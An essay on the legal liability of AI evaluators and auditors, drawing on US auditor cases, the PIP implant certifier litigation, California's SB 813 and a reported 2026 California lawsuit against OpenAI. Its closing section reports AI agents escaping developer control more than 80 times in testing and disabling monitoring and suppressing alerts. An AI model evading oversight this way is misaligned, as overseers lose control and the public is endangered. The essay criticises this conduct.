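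Many other states follow a somewhat broader rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law. Under this rule, an auditor can be liable to a limited group of people if it intended its information to guide them or knew that its client intended to give them the information. Those people must have justifiably relied on the information in the transaction the auditor had in mind or one much like it.

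California adopted this approach in *Bily v Arthur Young* (1992). Investors lost money when Osborne Computer went bankrupt after Arthur Young had given the company's accounts a clean opinion. A jury found the auditor negligent and awarded about $4.3 million, but the state's Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that an auditor owes a general duty of care only to its client, but that the intended recipients of its report can sue for negligent misrepresentation.

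Suppose an AI evaluator writes a report knowing the developer will give it to three banks deciding whether to buy a coding agent. One bank buys the agent because of the report and loses $10 million when a safeguard fails. Under California's rule, the bank could have a claim against the evaluator for carelessness. A fourth bank that found the report online would have a much weaker claim.

Courts have been more willing to allow claims for physical injury. In *Hanberry v Hearst* (1969), a Californian woman slipped in new shoes that carried the seal of Good Housekeeping magazine. An appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher, which had neither made nor sold the shoes, for negligent misrepresentation. An evaluator that allowed its seal on a household robot could face a similar claim if the robot injured someone.

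Many victims of an AI failure will never have heard of the evaluator. If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital can't easily show that it relied on a report about another company's model. A physically harmed patient might instead argue that the evaluator took on work needed to protect people like them, but that claim is harder to win.

The rules therefore leave a large gap, but making evaluators liable for every missed fault would be a mistake. A team of six could not pay for the damage from a major cyberattack, and specialists might leave the field if one missed jailbreak could ruin them. It would be fairer to hold evaluators liable when they claim to have done tests they did not do, ignore obvious warning signs or hide a conflict of interest. Developers could carry insurance for failures that even a careful evaluator might miss. Even groups that opposed California's auditor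 register wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, according to a joint letter quoted by the Assembly committee.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French inspectors discovered this in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP's implants. The company went into liquidation, and a court later convicted its founder of fraud. Many women had little prospect of compensation from PIP, so they sued TÜV Rheinland, the German certification group that had approved PIP's quality system.

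TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that, under EU law, had to assess PIP's quality system before the company could sell its implants in Europe. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. PIP hid the industrial silicone before the visits. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland and argued that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

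The EU Court of Justice ruled on her case, C-219/15, in February 2017. It held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the role of notified bodies was to protect patients, but left it to national law to determine when a patient could claim damages from one. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim that June, because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to investigate further.

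French courts had already disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found against it in 2013, but an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015. In a separate case in January 2017, the Toulon court ordered the company to pay €60 million in provisional compensation to 20,000 women. France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, overturned the 2015 appeal decision in October 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal. In May 2021 that court held that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, which opened the way to compensation more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

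The litigation shows that a certifier can be liable to people who never hired it. The EU court reasoned from the purpose of the inspection, whereas negligent misrepresentation in the American cases depends on who read the report and relied on it. The EU court's approach makes liability to bystanders easier to justify when the law requires an audit to protect the public. METR and Accenture might not be liable in the same way, because they aren't notified bodies and their work at AI companies is voluntary.

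An auditor should also follow up contradictions. If an AI company says its filter ran all year but its billing records show no computing costs for the filter in March, the auditor should ask for the March logs. EU rules for medical devices have since become stricter and require an unannounced audit at least once every five years. An AI auditor could make surprise requests for a filter's current settings much more often, at little cost.

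### Should a passed audit protect the developer?

Early versions of California's SB 813 would have protected AI companies from some liability if they passed an audit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which a private body's certificate for a model or application would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered deployers and users as well as developers.

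Supporters wanted to make careful development commercially attractive. Developers often don't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable care, and a certificate would have given them a clear target. Expert bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature could amend a law. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, presented reduced legal risk as part of the bill's design. It also hoped to become one of the certifiers, so it had a stake in the outcome.

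The committee's analysis strongly criticised the defence. In one example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the developer for negligence. The only penalty the certifier would have risked under the bill was losing its designation. Certifiers competing for clients would also have had a reason to lower their standards.

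Removing a developer's liability once a safeguard is certified can weaken its financial incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a hypothetical developer could spend $1 million on monitoring that would reduce the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 to 2 per cent. If the developer had to pay for the accident, the monitoring would cut its expected liability from $5 million to $2 million, which would be worth the cost. If a certificate removed its liability, the monitoring would save it nothing in damages. A good certifier could still insist on the monitoring, but only if it knew about the danger.

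The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of claimants' lawyers, argued that developers didn't need a special defence. Courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards and can reject standards that are too weak.

In response, the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but a claimant could have rebutted that presumption with contrary evidence. This would have been a smaller obstacle for injured people, but still a significant one, because most of the evidence about a model is held by the company that built it.

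By January 2026, a Senate floor analysis no longer listed any protection from liability among the bill's provisions, although a leftover note on court costs still referred to the presumption. TechNet then objected, reasonably, that the scheme lacked clear incentives. Developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit that brings no legal benefit. A state can solve that problem by requiring the audit, as Illinois has done.

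In July 2026 the Assembly committee proposed the compromise that became law in September. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law also creates no liability solely for failing to follow such a standard. A judge or jury can therefore consider an audit, but must also look at what the company did.

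This is the best version. A passed audit is some evidence that a developer took care, and its weight should depend on what the auditor examined. An audit of staff training would be little help to a developer whose filter failed. The wording mentions only that an audit took place, not its result, so a claimant might also use an audit that had warned the developer about the fault. That gives developers a reason to avoid thorough audits or to keep criticism out of writing. A compulsory audit with a required written report would make both harder.

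### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents involving its agents. The state claims the company created a public nuisance and violated unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure covers losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

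Bonta argues that OpenAI was responsible for the safeguards around its own tests. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had already admitted that it did not monitor the agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The state also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

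Internal approval did not prevent the suit. Bonta had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company told the Associated Press that since the attack it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. Those reports are evidence of openness, but METR and Redwood's investigation did not cover whether the safeguards were effective. Even a favourable review of the new safeguards would not show that OpenAI had taken enough care in July.

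California has sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, which lets the state add others later, but so far the state has not named an outside evaluator.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000 in penalties. The court could count violations differently, but a penalty of that size would probably matter less to OpenAI than an order to change how it tests its models.

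The claim about misleading statements could also affect how developers use evaluations. A company that advertises a favourable report but leaves out its limits may give the state grounds for a similar claim, even if the evaluator's report was accurate. As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.
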